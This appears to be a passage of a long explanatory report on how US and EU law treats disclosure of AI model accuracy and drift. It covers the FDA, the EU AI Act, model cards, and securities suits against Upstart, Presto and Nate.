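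Drift is a different problem because the model stays the same while the hospital using it changes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A manufacturer that hasn't changed its model may have nothing to submit to the FDA, even if the model's accuracy is falling.

Reports of harm are also more likely to reveal a broken machine than a drifting model. A cancer detector with 95% sensitivity will miss about 10 of every 200 tumours. If drift doubles that to 20, each extra miss looks just like the expected ones, so individual doctors may not see a malfunction to report. To detect the change, someone would have to count the misses and compare the miss rate with that in the original test.

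The FDA has not decided how makers should do this counting. In its request for comment, the FDA (2025) asked for methods to detect, assess and mitigate changes in performance after release. Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance in use. Some companies and experts want the FDA to have such powers, while others argue that its existing ones are enough.

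### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to declare the systems' accuracy. These systems include AI for credit scoring and hiring, and AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices. A detector sold to marketers would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act's accuracy duties would not have covered most of Workado's business.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must state the system's level of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, providers must also address attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

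Article 13 lists what the instructions must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The list includes:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data
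- any changes to the system and its performance that the provider has planned in advance

The Act addresses distribution shift most directly in its item on foreseeable circumstances. For example, the pathology model that Guan and Zhou tested had an AUC about 0.25 lower on images from one make of scanner. If a company sold a diagnostic tool based on that model and knew about the drop, it could not give hospitals a single figure without mentioning the scanner.

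The Act sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no metric. A provider with ADNEX's results could argue for declaring its AUC of 0.91, though a hospital might care more that the model flagged 36% of benign tumours as possible cancers. Technical standards should eventually narrow the choice of metric, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their 2025 deadline for the main standards.

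The 2024 text applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Because the standards were delayed, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A new credit model sold today needs a declared accuracy figure under the original dates but not under the postponed ones.

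Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after the sale and throughout its life, under a written plan, and to check that the system still complies. The deployer often has the most important data. For example, a bank knows which borrowers defaulted, but the company that sold it the model may not. The Act requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider of risks, but it doesn't give the provider automatic access to every outcome. Without those outcomes, the provider might be able to measure only drift in the inputs.

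### Model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that trained models come with a short document called a model card. The card describes the model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit, its data, and its test results broken down by relevant groups and conditions. System cards apply the idea to a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around a model. Developers of large language models now use these cards mainly to report abilities and safety tests.

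In model and system cards, developers usually list uses they advise against and warn that performance may vary on unfamiliar inputs, but they seldom report measured accuracy on those inputs. They more often publish measurements for adversarial inputs, such as the prompt-injection results in recent system cards. A buyer can't calculate an error rate for ordinary work from these results.

A model card helps the end customer only if each company that resells the model passes on the relevant parts. In the Workado case, the students had put "academic" in the model's name and posted its poor results on non-academic text. Customers bought a product with a different name from a different company, whose advertisements mentioned neither the original name nor the poor results.

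Some laws now require such documents, though their requirements differ. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare and update documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also carry out and document adversarial testing. Neither duty requires developers to publish a table of error rates.

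California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified one, and lets them do so in a system card. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. A developer can meet these requirements without stating how often the model answers ordinary questions wrongly.

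A US rule on health records comes closer to the original idea. Since January 2025, it has required certified record systems that supply predictive models to give hospitals access to a standard set of facts about each model, including how the developer tested it on outside data and monitors it over time. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing this requirement.

### When accuracy falls after the sale

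Suppose a seller measures 97% accuracy, tells its customers, and a year later measures 92%. The regimes differ on whether it has to tell the people who already bought the product:

| Regime | Must the seller tell existing customers? |
|---|---|
| FTC Act | No general duty, but the seller must stop advertising 97% |
| Workado order | No, beyond the one email about the settlement |
| Pieces settlement | Only if the fall makes some use of the product harmful |
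| US device law | Not for the fall alone; a safety recall or a change control plan may require a notice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if the system no longer meets the Act's requirements |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Must update the documentation for companies that build on the model, if the fall affects what it says |
| California's SB 53 | No, although a substantially modified model needs a new report |

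The FTC's position is less clear for subscriptions than for single purchases. A seller that leaves a 97% accuracy claim on its renewal page is repeating the claim to customers who renew. The agency could also argue that charging the monthly fee while hiding a known fall in accuracy is deceptive, but the Workado order does not settle that point.

The EU's duty, under Article 20, is the strongest. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable. If accuracy has dropped well below the declared level, the declaration is wrong and the duty probably applies. That gives providers a reason to declare lower accuracy than they measured. A provider whose system tested at 97% but who declared 90% could lose seven points before the declaration became false. But a low declaration would also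 lose sales to buyers who compare declared figures.

A duty to report a fall in accuracy has little effect unless someone is required to measure it. Under US advertising law, a seller that stops advertising its model's accuracy can also stop measuring it, and will then have no fall to report. Article 72 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to collect performance data.

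If sellers had to notify customers after every bad result, some notices would be false alarms. A seller that checks accuracy monthly, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when accuracy hasn't changed. Customers who receive several such notices may start to ignore them. Small audits can also miss a real fall. If a seller declares 97% accuracy and an audit of 400 cases finds 95.5%, the margin of error is about two points, so the seller can't rule out that accuracy is still 97%.

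Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate a better rule into the contract. For example, the vendor could agree to audit 1,000 random cases every quarter and notify the customer within 30 days if measured accuracy is below 95%. Each audit would almost never trigger a false notice if true accuracy stayed at 97%, but would have about a 99% chance of triggering a notice if it fell to 93%. Individual subscribers, such as those who paid $49 a month for Workado's detector, can rarely negotiate such terms.

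## What investors must be told about model performance

A fall in a model's accuracy can also hurt investors who have never used it. If a lender earns most of its revenue from loans that a model approves, its shares may drop when the model starts to misjudge borrowers. US securities law has no general rule requiring public companies to publish accuracy figures for their models, but it prohibits misleading investors about important facts. Most investor lawsuits over AI performance rely on that prohibition.

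The main rule is Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Part (b) makes it unlawful, in connection with buying or selling securities, to make an untrue statement of a material fact or to leave one out if the omission makes other statements misleading.

Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. An honest mistake about a model's accuracy is therefore not securities fraud, although the same mistake in an advertisement can break the FTC's substantiation rule. Investors must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. When shares trade in an efficient market, courts usually presume reliance, on the theory that the price reflects public statements.

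### Material facts

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set that standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and applied it to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). For an event that may or may not happen, courts consider both how probable it is and how large its effect would be. A 10% chance of losing half the company's revenue can be material even if the certain loss of a minor product is not.

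The same drop in accuracy can be material at one company and trivial at another. Few shareholders would care if an online shop's model for sorting customer emails fell from 97% to 90% accuracy. A much smaller decline could matter at a company whose only product is a credit model.

A company can't dismiss a bad result simply because the sample was small. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had received reports that its nasal cold remedy caused some users to lose their sense of smell. It argued that the reports weren't material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, because investors and doctors act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. By the same reasoning, an audit that puts accuracy at 93%, give or take five points, might be material to investors who were told 97%, even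 though the margin of error includes 97%.

### Half-truths and silence

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company's failure to disclose required information violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. Macquarie's subsidiary stored fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the sulphur content of ships' fuel. Investors argued that Macquarie should have discussed the coming restriction under Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires companies to describe known trends likely to have a material effect on their results.

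Suppose that a model's accuracy was 97% in February and 85% in June, that the company knows both figures, and that the drop is material:

| What the company tells investors | Can investors sue under Rule 10b-5(b)? |
|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | No |
| In March: "Our model scored 97% in February" | Generally no, because the statement was true |
| In July: "Our model is 97% accurate" | Yes, because the statement is false |
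| In July: "Our model scored 97% in February", with no mention of June | Probably, because it suggests that accuracy is still about 97% |

The March statement is the hardest of these. Some courts recognise a narrow duty to update a statement that was true when the company made it, but others do not. Even where the duty exists, it seldom covers a plain report of past results. A company can therefore often publish a good figure and then say nothing more about it.

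The SEC can still enforce Item 303. Investors also have broader rights when a company first sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue over a registration statement that leaves out a material fact the rules require, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

### Vague praise, forecasts and opinions

Courts generally treat vague praise such as "world-class technology" as puffery, which is not material because reasonable investors do not base decisions on it. The easier a statement is to check, the riskier it is for the company. "Our model is excellent" is probably puffery, but "our model approves 20% more applicants at the same loss rate" can be shown to be true or false.

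The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts separate protection. In a private lawsuit, a company is generally not liable for a forecast if it labels it as one and includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings or statements about the present, so it could apply to "we expect the new model to increase revenue" but not to "the new model is increasing revenue."

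In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion may still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, an executive who says "we believe the model is ready for a recession" may mislead them if the company has never tested the model on data from one.

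### Warnings about problems that have already happened

Public companies list their main risks in the "risk factors" section of their filings. A warning there can be a half-truth if it describes a problem as merely possible when it has already occurred. Facebook, for example, warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Investors sued, alleging that the company already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on the question.

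The warning "Our model may become less accurate if economic conditions change" is fair in a stable year. If the company has already measured a serious fall in accuracy, the same warning could lead investors to think that no such fall has happened.

### Upstart and the end of cheap credit

Upstart's model estimates how likely loan applicants are to repay. The company arranges loans for banks and credit unions and earns most of its revenue from fees. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), banks, credit unions and institutional investors funded or bought 92% of the loans by value in the first half of 2026, and Upstart kept the other 8%. Its revenue therefore depends on how many applicants accept a loan and how much outside money is available to fund the loans.

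Rising interest rates can make loans more expensive and reduce the number of borrowers who accept them, even if the model predicts repayment perfectly. Take a one-year loan that has a 10% chance of total loss. An investor who wants an 8% return has to charge 20% interest, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. If market rates rise and the investor wants 11%, the charge goes up to 23.3%, and some borrowers will turn the loan down. A worse economy can also reduce returns. If the chance of loss rises to 13% and the interest charge stays at 20%, the investor's return falls to 4.4%.

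Upstart's shares had risen enormously in 2021, but in May 2022 the company cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.25 billion, and the shares lost more than half their value in a day. Investors sued that month in California. As the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse summarises the complaint, they alleged that Upstart had hidden three things:

- Its model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates.
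- Fewer applicants were therefore ending up with loans.
- The company was likely to have to fund loans with its own money.

The plaintiff dropped the California case in July 2022, and a related case continued in Ohio.

On 29 September 2023, Judge Algenon Marbley dismissed some of the Ohio claims and let others proceed. According to the legal news service Mealey's (2023), he treated statements about the model's "magical" abilities, which would "shine" in risky periods, as optimism and puffery. But he held that investors could sue over the statement that the model could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems during such periods, because it was verifiable.

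To verify the claim, an analyst could run Upstart's model and a traditional one on the same applicants, set both to the same expected loss rate, and compare how many each approves and at what interest rate. The applicants would have to come from a difficult economic period, because the claim was about such a period, so a good result from 2019 would not be enough.

At this stage a court assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling did not establish that Upstart's claim was false. Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors' AI Suit* (2023) reports that Marbley also rejected the claims against Third Point, an early investor that had sold all its Upstart shares. Third Point's lawyers, Willkie (2023), said the suit sought more than $2.2 billion.

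In August 2024 the judge refused Upstart's request to reconsider. On 27 March 2025 the court allowed the investors to sue as a class. According to Law360's *Crain v. Upstart Holdings, Inc. et al* (2022), a case page with later news, the shareholders allege a $2.7 billion scheme of insider share sales. In September 2025 the court let them file a new complaint that brought Third Point back into the case.

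The case had no final outcome by August 2026, more than four years after the original lawsuit. According to Upstart's report for the quarter to June 2026, the court had not set a hearing on Third Point's latest motion to dismiss. Upstart considers the remaining claims meritless and cannot estimate its possible loss. Shareholders have also filed seven lawsuits on the company's behalf against its directors and executives, all now paused. Nobody has established how well the model worked in 2021 and 2022, though the court has decided which claims investors may sue over.

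### Model 22

In 2026 an investor sued Upstart, complaining that a newer version of its model responded too much to the economy. Investors had complained in a 2022 lawsuit that the model responded too little.

Upstart launched Model 22 in early May 2025. On 14 May it held an investor event called AI Day, where its presentation said that model accuracy drives more approvals. On 5 August it reported that its conversion rate, the share of applicants who end up with a loan, had risen from 19% to 24% in a quarter, and credited Model 22 above all. It also raised its forecasts for the year. Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*, the complaint in the 2026 case, gives the figures:

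| Date of forecast | Revenue for 2025 | Of which fees |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $1.000 billion | $920 million |
| May 2025 | $1.010 billion | $920 million |
| August 2025 | $1.055 billion | $990 million |
| November 2025 | $1.035 billion | $946 million |

On 4 November 2025 Upstart reported third-quarter revenue of $277 million, about 1% below its forecast of $280 million. It forecast $288 million for the fourth quarter, while analysts had expected $303.7 million. The conversion rate had fallen from 23.9% to 20.6%. That would have meant 14% fewer loans from the same number of applicants, but applications had grown.

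Executives told analysts the model had responded to signs of a weaker economy in July and August by approving slightly fewer people and charging more. Dave Girouard, then chief executive, called this a "speed bump" and said the system was behaving as designed. He said the model may have overreacted, but that this was better than underreacting. The next day the shares fell $4.49, or 9.71%, to $41.75.

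Girouard's preference makes sense for the people who fund the loans. If the model is too cautious, they miss some good loans, but if it is not cautious enough, they lose money on bad ones. Excess caution hurts Upstart's own shareholders more directly, because Upstart earns no fee on a loan that nobody makes. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' legal liability, found the case surprising because its author would have expected a lending model to cause trouble by being too liberal.

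Paul Gu, then Upstart's chief technology officer, gave a statistical explanation. Upstart adjusts its model using recent repayments, but its borrowers are a small sample of the economy. If the true default rate is 10% and the company measures it on 10,000 loans, chance alone can easily move the result by 0.6 percentage points in either direction. A model that responds quickly to each new measurement will sometimes raise prices when the true default rate has not changed. Gu said that Upstart had found techniques to cut this measurement error by about half. Such techniques often average over more data, and averaging over a longer period would make the model slower to respond to a real downturn.

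### The accuracy figure that Upstart gave

On the August call, Gu also said that Model 22 had increased Upstart's "separation accuracy advantage" over a textbook credit model by 17 percentage points, to 171.2%. Gu described this as equivalent to reducing the "inaccuracy remaining to be solved" to 87.5%.

These figures can both describe the same model, although they sound very different. If 87.5% of the inaccuracy remains, Model 22 has removed 12.5% of it. An advantage of 171.2% over the textbook model would then mean that the textbook model removes about 4.6%, because 4.6% × 2.712 = 12.5%. On this reading, the 17-point gain raised the share of inaccuracy removed by less than one point, from about 11.7% to 12.5%. An investor told only about the 17-point gain could easily overestimate the change.

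The measure also seems to describe how well the model ranks risky borrowers apart from safe ones. Like a high AUC, a figure of 171.2% could therefore be correct even if the model overestimated everyone's risk and approved too few people. Investors who wanted to predict revenue also needed to know how well the model was calibrated.

### The claims in the Model 22 case

Anthony Dunn, an Upstart investor, sued the company in federal court in California on 7 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026), it is at least the second securities suit over the company's risk algorithms. The proposed class covers people who bought Upstart securities between 14 May and 4 November 2025. Dunn alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic signals, that Upstart therefore overstated the model's accuracy, and that the company's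 revenue forecast was unreliable.

Several of the statements it challenges will be hard to attack:

| Statement | Likely difficulty for the investors |
|---|---|
| Model accuracy drives more approvals | Upstart may call it too general to mislead anyone |
| The conversion rate rose to 24% in the second quarter | It reports a past result, and the complaint doesn't give a different figure |
| Separation accuracy advantage of 171.2% | The complaint alleges overreaction, which this measure may not cover |
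| Revenue of about $1.055 billion in 2025 | It is a forecast, so the 1995 law may protect it |

The investors' better argument is that these statements were half-truths. If executives already knew in August that the model was reducing approvals, praising its effect on approvals without saying so could have misled investors. The complaint also alleges that Upstart violated Item 303 by not disclosing a known trend. After *Macquarie*, that allegation helps only if the omission made something Upstart said misleading.

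Timing is therefore crucial. By 5 August the third quarter was more than a third over, and the economic index the model follows had started to rise in July. Gu later said that Upstart had been "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative in earlier parts of the quarter. In their complaint, the investors treat this as an admission. It helps their case, but Gu did not say whether Upstart made the choice before 5 August, and executives could know the model was cautious without knowing that revenue would miss its forecast. The investors also stress that three executives sold shares worth about $15 million during the period. Courts give such sales more weight when they depart from an executive's usual pattern.

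Upstart could argue that the miss was small, since revenue was only 1% below forecast and its reduced forecast for the year was still $25 million above the one it gave in May. But its shares fell $4.49, taking roughly $440 million off the company's market value, which suggests that investors cared about the news. They may have been reacting partly to the weak fourth-quarter forecast or to doubts about whether anyone could predict the model's behaviour.

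Law360's *Dunn v. Upstart Holdings, Inc. et al* (2026) lists James Donato as the judge. The deadline for investors to ask to lead the case was 8 June 2026. There is no reported ruling on the merits, so the allegations about Model 22 remain unproven. Upstart's report for the quarter to June describes the Ohio class action and the related suits but not this case. The company may consider it immaterial, or the case may have changed since April.

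### Presto, Nate and hidden human work

The SEC's case against Presto Automation was simpler, because it concerned how the product worked at the time. Presto sold a voice system that took drive-through orders at restaurants. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors in two ways. For a time, the company did not disclose that the speech recognition in its installed units belonged to another company. After introducing its own version, it claimed the product eliminated the need for people to take orders, although the vast majority of orders required human help.

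Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company not to commit further violations but imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances. The order relied partly on a provision that covers negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that Presto intended to deceive.

The definition of "human help" matters a great deal in such a case. Suppose a system takes 1,000 orders, restaurant staff step in on 50, and remote workers correct or enter 700 of the others. A seller could report that 95% of orders needed no help from restaurant staff, even though the software completed only 25% by itself. Upstart (2026) defines its automation figure more carefully, reporting that 91% of loans in the first half of 2026 were fully automated "with no human intervention by Upstart". This figure measures how much work the software does, so it doesn't show how many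 of the loans were good decisions.

In a more extreme case, US prosecutors and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, in April 2025 of raising more than $40 million by falsely claiming that AI completed users' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero. Unlike the SEC's findings in the Presto order, these were allegations. The ban on securities fraud covers private companies, such as Nate, as well as public ones.

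The legal question is harder when a model worked at first and later lost accuracy, because investors would have to show when accuracy fell, when executives found out and what they said afterwards. A lender may not learn for months that its new loans are going bad, so Upstart's executives may have believed everything they said in August 2025. Presto, by contrast, almost certainly knew that it was using remote workers to take orders, and it could count their interventions on the day they happened.

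### General warnings and specific results

Risk factors can vary widely in how much detail they give about model error. In one passage of its 2026 report, Upstart says that credit performance depends partly on factors its models do not predict, such as economic conditions. This general warning would be equally true in good and bad years.

In a far more useful passage, Upstart discloses that, as of 30 June 2026, it expected its personal loans (excluding small-dollar loans) from five quarters to earn less than the target it set when it made them. The quarters run from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, plus the fourth quarter of 2024. Investors can compare this list with earlier reports to see whether it is getting longer.

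Specific statements are also easier to correct than a warning that models "may not perform as expected", because mistakes in them are easier to notice. Upstart's original report, filed on 4 August, gave a date as the fourth quarter of 2025 instead of 2024, and the company filed an amended report solely to fix it.

Even Upstart's specific sentence identifies the weak quarters without giving the size of each shortfall. A loan can underperform because the economy worsened, because the model ranked borrowers badly, or both, and the sentence doesn't separate these causes. The shortfalls are also partly forecasts, since some of the loans have years left to run. The sentence is still closer to an accuracy report than most risk factors are, because it compares what Upstart predicted with what it now expects.

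Upstart also changed its definition of conversion rate from the fourth quarter of 2025 and recalculated earlier figures to match. An investor therefore can't compare a new figure with the 20.6% from November without checking that both use the same definition. Since 2020, the SEC has advised companies that publish such metrics to define them, explain how they calculate them, and disclose important changes in method. Upstart announced the change and pointed investors to a fuller explanation. In 2026 it also stopped giving quarterly forecasts, citing its long-term focus, so investors have fewer chances to see a model fall short.

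### The advisory committee's proposal

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended new guidance on AI disclosure. It proposed that companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", describe any board oversight of its use, and report separately on its material effects on internal operations and on consumers.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, argued that existing rules require companies to tell investors about material effects of new technology, and warned against writing detailed requirements for each new development. The SEC must consider the committee's recommendations but does not have to adopt them.

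The proposal would have improved the descriptions of AI in company reports, but it would not necessarily have made companies disclose how often their AI fails. A lender could have defined its model, named the directors who oversee it and described its effect on approvals without giving an error rate. The committee's request for material effects might have led Upstart to disclose the fall in its conversion rate, but Upstart did so anyway when it reported its results.

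### Counts of AI lawsuits

By The D&O Diary's count, the Model 22 suit was the eighth AI-related securities suit of 2026. Cornerstone Research and Stanford, which track securities class actions, counted 7 AI-related filings in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. If suits continued at the early 2026 rate, the year's total would be about 30. But with only eight suits in 14 weeks, the underlying annual rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 59. The D&O Diary may also define "AI-related" differently from Cornerstone and Stanford.

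These counts include suits over exaggerated claims about using AI, disappointing demand for AI products and many other matters, so they do not measure how often models lose accuracy. They may also miss cases where accuracy fell, because investors who never learn of the drop have no reason to sue, and those who do learn of it may have no claim if the company had said nothing about accuracy.

### Existing rules or specific metrics

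The argument for leaving the rules alone is that materiality adapts to each company. A lender, a hospital-software company and a robotaxi operator need different measures of error, and a single required percentage would probably mislead investors in at least one of them. The Ohio case also shows that companies already face large claims over statements about a model that can be checked. Required metrics might encourage companies to choose easy tests, and could help competitors or attackers.

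This approach's main weakness is that it rewards vagueness. Upstart could safely use the word "magical", but its more informative claim about approvals and rates exposed it to years of litigation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to praise its model in general terms and publish no figures. After *Macquarie*, private investors can't sue over that silence under Rule 10b-5(b). The SEC can enforce Item 303, but it must first discover that the company knew of a trend.

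Lawsuits are also a slow way to learn how accurate a model is. Most securities class actions end in dismissal or settlement, and neither requires a court to decide how well a model worked. Investors who sued Upstart in 2022 still don't know how well its model worked, and the company has since replaced it.

A narrower rule would avoid most of the objections to a universal metric. It could apply only to companies whose revenue depends heavily on a model's predictions, and require them to compare past predictions with outcomes each year, using a measure they choose and don't change from year to year. A table of predicted and actual losses, grouped by the quarter in which the loans were made, would be enough for a lender. The lender could mark the figures for recent loans as provisional because their final outcomes would not yet be known.

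Investors could not have used such a table to predict that Model 22 would approve fewer loans in the summer of 2025, because the table would have left out the loans Upstart did not make. They would also have needed the approval rate and an estimate of how much it changes when the economic index moves. Upstart could calculate that estimate by running the same applicants through the model at several values of the index. If the estimate had shown that a modest rise in the index cut approvals by a tenth, investors would have known in August that the revenue forecast depended on the index staying low.
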